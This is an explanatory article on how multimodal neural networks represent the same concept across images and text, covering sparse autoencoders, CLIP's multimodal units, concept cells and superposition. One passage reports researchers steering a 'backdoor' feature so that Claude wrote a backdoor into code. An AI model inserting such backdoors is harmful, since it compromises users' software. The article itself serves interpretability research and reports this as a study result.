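# Why neural networks merge text, images and symbols into shared features, and when they keep them separate

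## What does it mean for a network to merge text, images and symbols?

A multimodal neural network accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text and images and often audio. The same entity can appear in these inputs in very different forms. Spider-Man may appear in a photograph of someone in costume, in a comic-book drawing, as the letters "Spider-Man" on a poster inside a picture, or as a typed name in a message. As raw data, the first three are very different grids of pixels, and the fourth is a short sequence of integers. A network may still answer the same question correctly about all four, and researchers want to know whether it uses one internal feature or several to do so.

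What it means for a network to merge text, images and symbols depends on which internal quantity researchers compare. The choice matters because a monitor built from typed text will detect the same content in a picture only if the two forms share the quantity it measures.

### Activations, units, directions and features

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. A unit, or neuron, is one position in that list, and its value depends on the input. A layer with $m$ units turns every input into a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit. The dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how much of a direction an activation contains. The simplest direction is a single unit, with weight 1 on its position and 0 on the rest.

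A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the usual model of how a layer stores features, the linear representation hypothesis:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The formula does not require a direction to match a single unit, or the directions to be perpendicular. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap (superposition). A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. For example, two arrows from one point define a plane.

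Nobody knows a trained network's directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them. It approximates each activation $a$ as a sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ come from a large learned dictionary of directions and nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero. The SAE computes the weights by multiplying the activation by a matrix and discarding small values, and it is trained to minimise the squared difference between the activation and the sum.

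The result is only an estimate. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 4,096 directions several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. The average similarity between the resulting dictionaries was only 0.16. But 512 of the directions carried about 99% of the total weight, and their similarity was 0.92. So we can place some trust in an SAE's heavily used directions, but much less in its rarely used ones.

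### Where the three model designs share weights

A dual encoder consists of two networks, one for each modality, that share an output space but no weights. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the standard example. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the design as an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, each mapping its input to a point on a sphere in a joint embedding space. Training raises the dot product $\langle f(x), g(y)\rangle$ for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Even in the joint space, image points and text points settle in different regions (the modality gap).

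One exception is a single-tower version of CLIP, in which one transformer (the standard architecture for language models) processes both text and images. Only the first step, which turns image patches or pieces of words into vectors, is separate for each. *CLIPPO* (2022) shares this step too, by rendering all text as images.

An adapter model joins an image encoder to a language model through a connecting layer. The encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, and the connector translates these into the format of the language model's input. Picture and text then pass through the same layers, while only images pass through the encoder and connector. The connector can be much smaller than the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 50 million parameters between Kimi K2.6's vision encoder and the text-only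 models GLM 5.2 and 5.3, keeping the encoder and language models frozen. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). When the language model is frozen like this, all the weights that images and text share come from training on text.

A natively multimodal model is trained on several modalities together from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) also require that it use no pretrained language model or vision encoder. They distinguish early fusion, where one transformer processes all modalities with almost no modality-specific parameters, from late fusion, where separate components process each modality first.

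The term "natively multimodal" is used loosely, though. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) excludes models made by attaching encoders to a language model afterwards, while Google DeepMind applies the term to the whole Gemma 4 family. Most models in that family have a frozen vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters. Only the 12-billion-parameter model has no vision encoder, and instead uses a single matrix to project raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model.

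The word "native" is therefore a poor guide to where the weights are shared. The fusion boundary is a better guide. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first layer in which image tokens and text tokens can interact. (Tokens are the pieces, such as image patches or parts of words, that a transformer processes as a sequence.) Some weights past the boundary may still serve only one modality, since a designer can put vision-only modules inside the shared layers.

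Shared weights also do not guarantee shared processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoder-free Gemma model, in which sound, pictures and text can interact from the first of 48 layers. When the model was given the same speech recording alongside different texts and images, the activations for the recording hardly changed up to layer 12. The early layers had in effect become an encoder without being designed as one. This is evidence about how much information the modalities exchange, but it leaves open whether they share features, because two streams that never exchange information could still use the same directions.

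### Pictured words and typed words

Most models receive the typed name "Spider-Man" as tokens from a vocabulary and look up a vector for each token. They receive a photograph or drawing of Spider-Man, or his name printed on a poster, as pixels through a separate image channel.

Merging a pictured word with photographs is a different task from merging a typed word with photographs. With a pictured word, an image network has to recognise the letter shapes and then connect the word to an object that looks nothing like it. With a typed word, a model receives the word's identity directly but has to align two channels that start out with nothing in common. The best-known multimodal unit merges pictured words with photographs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported it in CLIP. According to OpenAI's summary, it responds to a picture of a spider,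 a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man in costume or drawn, all of which the network receives as pixels.

An image encoder can do the first kind of merging without a text encoder at test time. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska et al., 2022) tested whether CLIP's image encoder alone could match a picture of a word, such as "playground", to a photograph of what the word names. The encoder matched them far more often than chance, though less accurately than the full model matches photographs to typed words.

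A network can learn to recognise both objects and their written names without linking the two. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained a classifier on an encoder's activations for photographs and tested it on images of the same objects' written names, then did the reverse. They compared CLIP with two encoders of similar size, about a billion parameters, that had learned from the same data without captions. All three learned to recognise photographs and written words, but the classifier transferred between them only in CLIP, and only in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The other two could tell "horse" from other words and horses from other animals, but had almost nothing linking the word to the animal. A much larger caption-free encoder, with 7 billion parameters and more training data, showed some transfer, so captions help a great deal but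 may not be necessary.

Inferring separate features from different behaviour is risky, because a model may represent two versions of a problem in much the same way and still respond to them differently. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same school mathematics problems as typed text and as images of text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of the typed problems and 31% of the pictured ones, whereas InternVL3.5-8B solved 95% of both. The main cause of such gaps was that models wrote much shorter answers when given an image and skipped the intermediate steps.

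### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers use "shared" in at least four senses, and a toy layer with two units is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the layer represents three concepts, each presented as either a photograph or a typed name. Each pair of numbers below gives the values of unit 1 and unit 2.

| Case | Input | Spider-Man | Horse | Ship | Shared between the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
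| A | Photograph | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | Directions and distances, but no unit of Spider-Man's own |
| | Typed | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | |
| B | Photograph | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | The unit for Spider-Man, but not the direction |
| | Typed | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | |
| C | Photograph | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Distances, after a rotation |
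| | Typed | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | |
| D | Photograph | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Function only |
| | Typed | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | |

In case B, unit 1 has the value 1 for both the typed name and the photograph of Spider-Man, and 0 for everything else. Anyone who checks units one at a time would correctly call it multimodal. But the whole activation for the typed name is closer in direction to the activation for the photographed horse than to the one for the photographed Spider-Man. Its cosine is 0.89 with the horse and 0.45 with Spider-Man, where cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

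In case A, by contrast, Spider-Man's photograph and name coincide exactly, yet unit 1 is as active for the ship as for Spider-Man, and unit 2 is as active for the horse. A readout along the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives 1 for Spider-Man and 0 for the other two. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that what a unit responds to depends on the choice of axes, while the angles between features do not. Failing to find a unit for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. OpenAI never found a "San Francisco" unit in CLIP, although the model could often recognise photographs of the city. The researchers suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complex shape.

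Merging can mean that a network represents a concept with **the same direction** whether it appears in an image or in text. One can test this by deriving a direction for each concept from images and another from text, then checking whether the text direction nearest to each image direction belongs to the same concept. In the model that *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) examines, the directions matched for 4% of concepts in layer 13, a third by layer 37 and two thirds by layer 53.

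*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a different test on a different model, Gemma 3 4B, and reports alignment from the first layer. The method takes the direction for the typed word "Jupiter", adjusts an image until its activation lines up with that direction, and asks a second model what the image shows. If the answer is "Jupiter", at least one recognisable picture of the planet lines up with the typed word's direction. This doesn't show that ordinary photographs of Jupiter do, which may partly explain why the two results seem to differ so much. A failure would be little evidence against alignment, because the search for an image may have gone wrong.

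In case C, the typed names form the same triangle as the photographs, rotated by 90 degrees. Spider-Man and the horse, for example, are 1.41 apart in both triangles. This match is no use to a monitor unless the rotation is known. A detector that recognizes photographs of Spider-Man by reading unit 1 gives 0 for the typed name "Spider-Man" and 1 for the typed name "ship".

Rotations get this special status because they, like reflections, preserve all distances and angles between examples, whereas a general linear map preserves neither (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave another reason for favouring the stricter standard. If a layer has more units than there are test examples, a suitable linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any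 other, so a match is not evidence of similarity.

Gupta and colleagues centred the embeddings of two separately trained CLIP-type models and fitted a rotation $Q$ on images alone. This rotation carried the first model's image embeddings close to the second's, and it did the same for text. The two models therefore arrange their embeddings in similar ways, even though each keeps images and text in separate regions, so a photograph and its caption are in different places.

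A network can compute the same function for photographs and typed names through different components. Case D moves the typed horse from (−1, 0) to (3, 0), so the photographs and typed names no longer form a common triangle. If one component reads unit 1 for photographs and another reads unit 2 for typed names, both give 1 for Spider-Man and 0 for the horse and the ship. The network therefore identifies Spider-Man correctly in both formats.

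*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in three adapter models. The researchers posed tasks such as counting objects once with an image and once with a text, and located the circuit for each version, meaning the subset of the model's components that performs the task. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. The researchers then swapped parts between the circuits. The components that process the question, and those that produce the answer, worked nearly as well in the other modality's circuit as in their own. Performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the components that process the image with those that process the text.

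## Which units respond to one entity in several forms?

### Concept cells in the human brain

The idea of a single unit that responds to one person in many forms comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their temporal lobes for clinical reasons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that one neuron fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Another fired for photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and for her written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 follow-up in which a neuron fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, written or spoken. It also fired, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

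Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that 314 of 1,415 neurons in 17 patients responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 of those 314 also responded to the written name. The researchers had screened 100 to 150 pictures per patient and kept up to twelve that evoked a response, so a neuron that responded only to someone they never showed would have looked unresponsive. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells also fired more while patients recalled the relevant person or object, before any picture appeared. This links the cells to memory, but only as a correlation, because the researchers did not switch the cells off.

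The response to the written name matters because a neuron can seem to represent a person when it is responding to how faces look. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found neurons that encode faces by visual features that different faces share, none of which a printed name has.

### A Halle Berry unit in a small network

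*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (Kim, Hannan and Kenyon, 2017) reported a similar pattern in an artificial network four years before the work on CLIP. Each training example paired a small photograph of a face with a picture of the person's printed name. Separate layers processed the two pictures and passed their outputs to a joint layer of 512 units.

The researchers compared two ways of computing the activations. Their sparse-coding model searched over 400 steps for a small set of units whose stored patterns added up to the input. Active units suppressed others with similar patterns, and errors in the higher layers fed back to the lower ones. The other model, an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input), had an equivalent layout but computed its activations in a single forward pass. In the sparse-coding model, 306 of the 512 joint units responded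 to both faces and names, compared with 27 of 512 in the autoencoder.

That count includes any unit that responds to both kinds of input, even if the face and name belong to different people. Individual units give better evidence for a shared concept. Unit 326 responded to Halle Berry's face alone and to her name alone, and a simple threshold on its activation identified her face with nearly 90% accuracy. However, the researchers had made such a unit more likely by adding photographs of Berry until she had 370, in a dataset with fewer than three per person on average. They did this because they expected frequent faces to produce dedicated units.

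Kim and colleagues did not switch off any units, and another of their results suggests that multimodal units were not essential for linking faces to names. Given only a face, both the autoencoder and the sparse-coding model produced a legible name about 70% of the time, although the autoencoder had less than a tenth as many multimodal units.

### Person, region and emotion units in CLIP

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder in four versions of the model, concentrating on a mid-sized one. They used three methods to work out what a unit responds to:

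- They searched a large dataset for the images that activate it most.
- They generated an image from scratch by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation (feature visualization).
- They rendered English words as pictures and looked for the words that activate it most.

The dataset search found the Spider-Man unit, number 244. The unit also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's secret identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. By comparison, a face unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

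The text these units respond to is always part of an image, because typed text never enters the image encoder. Goh and colleagues considered the match between images and typed captions an expected result of the training objective, so they found it less interesting than the fact that an image network had learned to read.

Goh and colleagues' most detailed case study is a Donald Trump unit, the only person unit they found in every CLIP model. They collected about 650 images across its full range of activation and labelled them by hand. Of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures and political slogans. Images of associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The researchers therefore compare these units to topics rather than to detectors of one individual. They also stress that CLIP represents the vast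 majority of people it recognizes with combinations of units, not a dedicated unit for each person.

Labelling images by activation level shows how often a strong response means Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces a strong response. Pictures of him that fail to activate the unit would be lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero, so the researchers also searched the web for photographs of named people giving speeches and measured the unit's response to each person.

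Region units, which make up about 4% of the layer by a conservative estimate, respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of local people. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. The general United States unit usually does not respond to places that activate a more specific unit, such as the one for the West Coast, so a lack of response does not show that a place is outside the unit's region. A unit can also respond to different things at different strengths. One African unit responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which were far more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity.

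Dozens of units respond to emotions. The happiness unit, for example, responds to smiles and to images of words such as "joy". CLIP's text encoder distinguishes many more emotions than there are emotion units, so Goh and colleagues estimated which combination of image units corresponds to each emotion word. They matched "bored" to the relaxed and grumpy units, and "surprised" to the celebration and shock units.

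Most of this evidence is correlational, but the emotion study included a causal check. For each combination they displayed, the researchers took the unit with the largest estimated contribution and raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, which increased the score for the corresponding emotion word. This shows that these units can influence CLIP's output, but not how much CLIP depends on them for ordinary photographs. Writing a word on an object often changes CLIP's classification, which is also causal evidence, but about pictured words rather than any particular unit.

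The researchers chose the units they describe from thousands, so the examples are weak evidence of how common multimodal units are. They also checked a sample of 50 units and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. But an interpretable unit may respond to only one form, such as a particular facial expression, so the 76% is not an estimate of the share of units that are multimodal.

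### Units that turn image content into words

In an adapter model, images and typed text pass through the same units, which allows a test that CLIP does not. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the language model, GPT-J, had learned only from text and the image encoder, BEIT, had learned only from images without captions. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, connected the two, while GPT-J's weights stayed frozen.

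The link between image content and readable words seemed to form inside GPT-J. To test whether the linear layer had already turned each image patch into something close to the vector for a relevant word, the researchers looked up the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each patch vector. These tokens matched the image no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors did.

To find the units responsible, they looked at the output weights in the transformer's feed-forward layers. Each unit has a fixed list of these weights. The layer multiplies the list by the unit's activation and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Converting a unit's output weights into scores over the vocabulary shows which words it promotes. For example, unit 2019 in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies", and is active on the parts of an image that contain a horse.

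The researchers ranked the units separately for each image and caption. For a word $c$ in the caption, unit $k$ received the score

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the unit's input before the activation function and $y_c$ is the model's score for the word. The derivative measures how much $y_c$ would change with a small change in $Z_k$. The product is thus a rough estimate of how much $y_c$ would fall if the unit were off.

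They then switched off the 6,400 highest-ranked units, about 1.4% of those in GPT-J's feed-forward layers, and the probability of the caption word fell by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random units from the same layers had little effect. In the example they show, switching off the highest-ranked units also changed the caption's meaning.

The drop in probability is much stronger evidence that these units affect GPT-J's output than a list of images that activate a unit, but it applies to a large group of units. The ranking had also selected them for their estimated effect on the same word whose probability the researchers measured, so a substantial drop is unsurprising. Some of the units may help GPT-J write "horse" in any context, including text alone. Their activity on image regions is evidence against that explanation for the best examples, but it doesn't rule it out for all 6,400.

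"Multimodal" also means something different for the GPT-J units. The Spider-Man unit in CLIP responds to several forms of input, whereas the GPT-J units respond to an image and promote a word in the output, such as "horse", which is not the same as responding to the typed word. But because GPT-J was frozen, these units must be reusing what the model learned from text.

### Editing units in LLaVA and InstructBLIP

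Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for similar units in two widely used adapter models. Their score for unit $i$ and word $t$ is

$$s_{i,t} = o_i \,(w_i \cdot v_t)$$

Here $o_i$ is the unit's activation just before the model writes the word, $w_i$ is the unit's list of output weights, and $v_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $t$. The formula includes only what the unit adds directly to the word's score. The derivative Schwettmann and colleagues used also includes effects that pass through later layers. This difference may be why Pan and colleagues found most of their units in the higher layers, whereas in GPT-J the top units were mainly in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

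The top unit in LLaVA for a photograph of a church promotes the words "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". Pan and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare the words each unit promotes with the noun in the caption, across 1,000 randomly sampled images. The average similarity for their units was 0.79 in LLaVA and 0.73 in InstructBLIP, compared with 0.65 and 0.34 for units found by the earlier method.

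Some units also recurred across images. The researchers took five images containing the same noun and counted how many of the top 100 units for each image were shared by all five. For the common nouns they report, the share was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP. Some of that overlap may occur because the model was about to write the same word each time.

Another test that Pan and colleagues present as evidence that the units are specific is weaker than it looks. In LLaVA, the top units had an average score of 2.33 for ten related words and 0.014 for random words. A large gap was almost guaranteed, because the researchers defined the related words as those that each unit promotes most.

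For causal evidence, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five units for a noun. In their example, the noun disappeared from the caption or the caption turned into gibberish, while the same noise in five random units changed nothing. Five units is far fewer than 6,400, but this result comes from one caption rather than a whole image dataset.

They then replaced the random noise with a calculated change. For each of the top units for "cat", they adjusted the output weights until the unit favoured a chosen word over "cat", while penalising large changes. A caption about a white cat sleeping in a tree then described a white monkey, or a white iPhone lying on a tree stump. In another test, they used one photograph to change "bird" to "cat". The edit also affected the caption of a second bird photograph, but left the caption of a river scene unchanged.

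These edits show that the chosen units are active when the model is about to name the animal, and that changing a few of them is enough to change the name. They are weaker evidence of what the units did before, because editing gives the units new output weights. An active unit with no previous connection to cats might also make the model output "monkey" if its weights changed enough. The noise test is more informative about the units' original role because it disrupts their existing effect without adding a new one.

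*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) extends the search to sound, covering non-speech sounds as well as the language being spoken and other qualities of speech besides the words. It also criticizes an earlier study of speech and text for comparing units only by their overlap, without testing whether the model relies on them.

### Features learned from text that respond to images

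In larger models, researchers now mostly study SAE features instead of units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. The SAEs' training data contained no images, yet some features also responded to relevant images.

The change of method matters because these features rarely correspond to single units. Templeton and colleagues checked features in their smallest SAE and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer.

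The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and also to a picture of it. Some features respond strongly to many images regardless of content, so Templeton and colleagues discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among the remaining features, followed by two for places and telephone numbers in San Francisco.

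Some of the matches are more abstract. A feature that responds to discussions of backdoors in software also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Another, for insecure code, responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures. These pictures look nothing like code, so visual resemblance can't explain the matches.

The evidence for typed text is both systematic and causal. Claude 3 Opus rated how well roughly 1,000 activating passages matched the description of each of four selected features, and it judged the strongest activations highly consistent with the descriptions. Templeton and colleagues also set features to artificial values while the model was answering. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and it wrote a backdoor into a program when they raised the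 backdoor feature.

The evidence for images is correlational and comes from selected examples. The steering demonstrations used typed prompts, so they show that a feature affects the model's answers, but not that it does so when a picture activates it. Switching off the bridge feature while Claude describes a photograph of the bridge would be a more direct test.

Training only on text also limits which features the SAE can find. Its dictionary contains directions that help reconstruct text activations, so any feature that also responds to an image is a candidate for a shared feature. Training does not reward the SAE for learning directions that the model uses only for images. The experiment can therefore show that shared features exist, but not what fraction of the model's image features are shared.

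*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) identifies multimodal features automatically, without hand-picked examples. For each SAE feature, the procedure collects the image patches and pieces of text that activate the feature. A separate model describes what the patches have in common and, independently, what the pieces of text have in common. The text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, a similar dual encoder, then measure how close the two descriptions are in meaning. The feature counts as multimodal if the descriptions agree.

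This makes it possible to classify a whole dictionary, but the labels depend on how the descriptions are worded. If the describing model wrote "red and blue costumes" for a feature's images and "Marvel heroes" for its text, a feature that responds to Spider-Man in both might not count as multimodal. The labels are also correlational, since they record what activates a feature and not how the model uses it.

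## Does a shared unit hold one concept or several unrelated ones?

A unit that responds to both Halle Berry's face and her printed name may represent Halle Berry. It may instead hold two separate features, one for the face and one for the name, which training has packed into the same unit to save room. The same inputs activate the unit in both cases, so a list of them can't show which is true. If the network has merged the two cues, later layers can use the unit as a sign of the person, whichever cue was present. If it has packed two separate features into the unit, later layers need some way to distinguish which one is active.

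### A toy model of packing

Researchers suspect packing because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to show how this could come about. They forced a list $x$ of $n$ features through a hidden layer with only $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and trained the network to recover the list on the other side:

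$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that the hidden layer assigns to feature $i$. The second step takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and adds an adjustable constant from the list $b$. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

The researchers controlled the features' sparsity and importance. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent from an input and so has the value 0. A feature that is present has a random value between 0 and 1. Importance is the weight $I_i$ given to feature $i$ in the error that training minimises, $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$. Floppy ears, for example, would have high importance for a classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

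One of these networks had only two dimensions for five features. With no sparsity, it represented just the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The opposite directions are a consequence of the ReLU. When feature $i$ alone is present at full strength, it adds this much to the error on another feature $j$:

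$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative. The ReLU then turns it into zero, as long as $b_j$ is not positive, so the overlap adds no error. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds error, and a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues compare three settings of the weights. $W = [1, 0]$ stores the first feature and drops the second, $W = [0, 1]$ does the reverse, and $W = [1, -1]$ stores both in the same dimension with opposite signs.

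Suppose the first feature is "Spider-Man's mask" and the second is "tax form". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each have the value 1 when present. With the packed weights and $b = 0$, the hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$:

- A mask alone gives $h = 1$ and the outputs (1, 0), which is correct.
- A tax form alone gives $h = -1$ and the outputs (0, 1), also correct.
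- A mask and a tax form together give $h = 0$ and the outputs (0, 0), so the network loses both.

If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Packing them together fails only on those inputs, while dropping the tax form fails on every tax form, or one input in 100. Each packing failure is twice as bad because both outputs are wrong, but the average error is still only about a fiftieth as large. The mask would have to be nearly 100 times as important as the tax form for dropping the form to be the better choice.

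The packed value is useful only to a readout that can separate positive values from negative ones. Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU recovers two such features almost perfectly when they are sparse enough, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Cues that occur together

Masks and tax forms are good candidates for sharing a unit because they almost never appear together. A picture and its caption are poor candidates because they often do. If the unit represented them with opposite signs, their signals would cancel when both reached that layer, even though the network would then have the most evidence for the concept they share.

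The toy network can also merge two cues by giving them weights of the same sign. With $W = [0.71, 0.71]$, both cues together give $h = 1.41$ and the outputs (1, 1). One cue alone gives 0.5 on both outputs, so the outputs are the same whichever cue is present. The table gives the share of inputs that each arrangement gets wrong when each cue is present on 1% of inputs.

| How often one cue accompanies the other | Packing (opposite signs) | Dropping one cue | Merging (same sign) |
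|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Only by chance | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| Half the time | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column puts merging at a disadvantage because the toy network has to recover each cue separately. A network that only needs to detect whether the input concerns Spider-Man can treat his face and his name alike. A shared feature may also save weights, since later layers need only one set of connections to read it.

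"Together" must mean in the same activation, which narrows the argument. It applies well to CLIP's image encoder, where a comic-book cover puts the drawing of Spider-Man and his printed name into one image. It does not apply to a photograph and its typed caption in CLIP, because no single activation contains both. In an adapter model, each image patch and each piece of text has its own activation, and information passes between them only as the layers mix them.

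So in much of a multimodal model, an image feature and a text feature are closer to the table's first row than to its last. Packing a pictured mask with the typed words "tax form" would do almost no harm there. If a unit there responds to both an image and a text, co-occurrence gives no reason to rule out packing.

### Groups of features that exclude each other

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) argues that mutual exclusion is a more basic condition for packing features together than sparsity. Sparsity makes any two features unlikely to occur together, but mutually exclusive features, such as "the subject of this sentence is Alice" and "the subject of this sentence is Bob", never do.

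A toy network of the same kind had 12 dimensions to represent 40 such features, split into two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of having exactly one active feature and otherwise had none. Training packed each group into a five-dimensional subspace, where its 20 directions overlapped. It placed the two subspaces at right angles, so features that could occur together never interfered. The network's reconstruction missed only about 6% of the variance.

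They then looked for such subspaces in trained language models, where nobody knows the features in advance. Their method rotates the activation space, cuts it into blocks of coordinates, and adjusts the rotation until each activation lies close to some other activation within every block. If a block holds one group of mutually exclusive features, its points fall along a few lines and so have near neighbours. In GPT-2 Small, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the identity of the previous word, and copied the resulting activations over, one subspace at a time. The effect was fairly concentrated in particular subspaces, with an average concentration score of 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation.

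The experiments on trained models used text, but the logic extends to images. An input that shows one entity in one form has one value for "which entity" and one for "which form", and most combinations are possible. We would then expect an entity subspace and a form subspace at right angles to each other. Within the entity subspace, Spider-Man's photograph and name would share one direction, which would overlap with the directions for other characters. A single unit in that subspace could therefore respond to both Spider-Man and someone quite different, even if the network had merged every form of Spider-Man perfectly.

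### The dispute over single units

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy model would apply to real networks. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had applied far too much of the model to real networks. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and worked on the 2021 study of CLIP's multimodal units.

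The original evidence included the most famous polysemantic unit, which responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars in the image classifier Inception v1. Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog units, apparently stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination. Almost no units in the last layer of Inception v1 had looked interpretable, but 99 to 100% did after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

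Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a unit starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the unit polysemantic, although each step made sense. A multimodal unit could form in the same way, for instance by first detecting spiders, then the printed word "spider", and then Spider-Man.

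Cammarata reports preliminary audits of a current model, Qwen3-32B, that treat a unit's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as a single function.

Counting poles separately can hide packing. In the worked example, the packed unit had the mask on its positive side and the tax form on its negative side. An audit by pole would record two clean poles, each with one concept, and miss the packing. The 90% figure is good evidence against the cruder view that every strong activation may mean one of many unrelated things. It is much weaker evidence about packing with opposite signs, which is the first kind to appear in the toy model.

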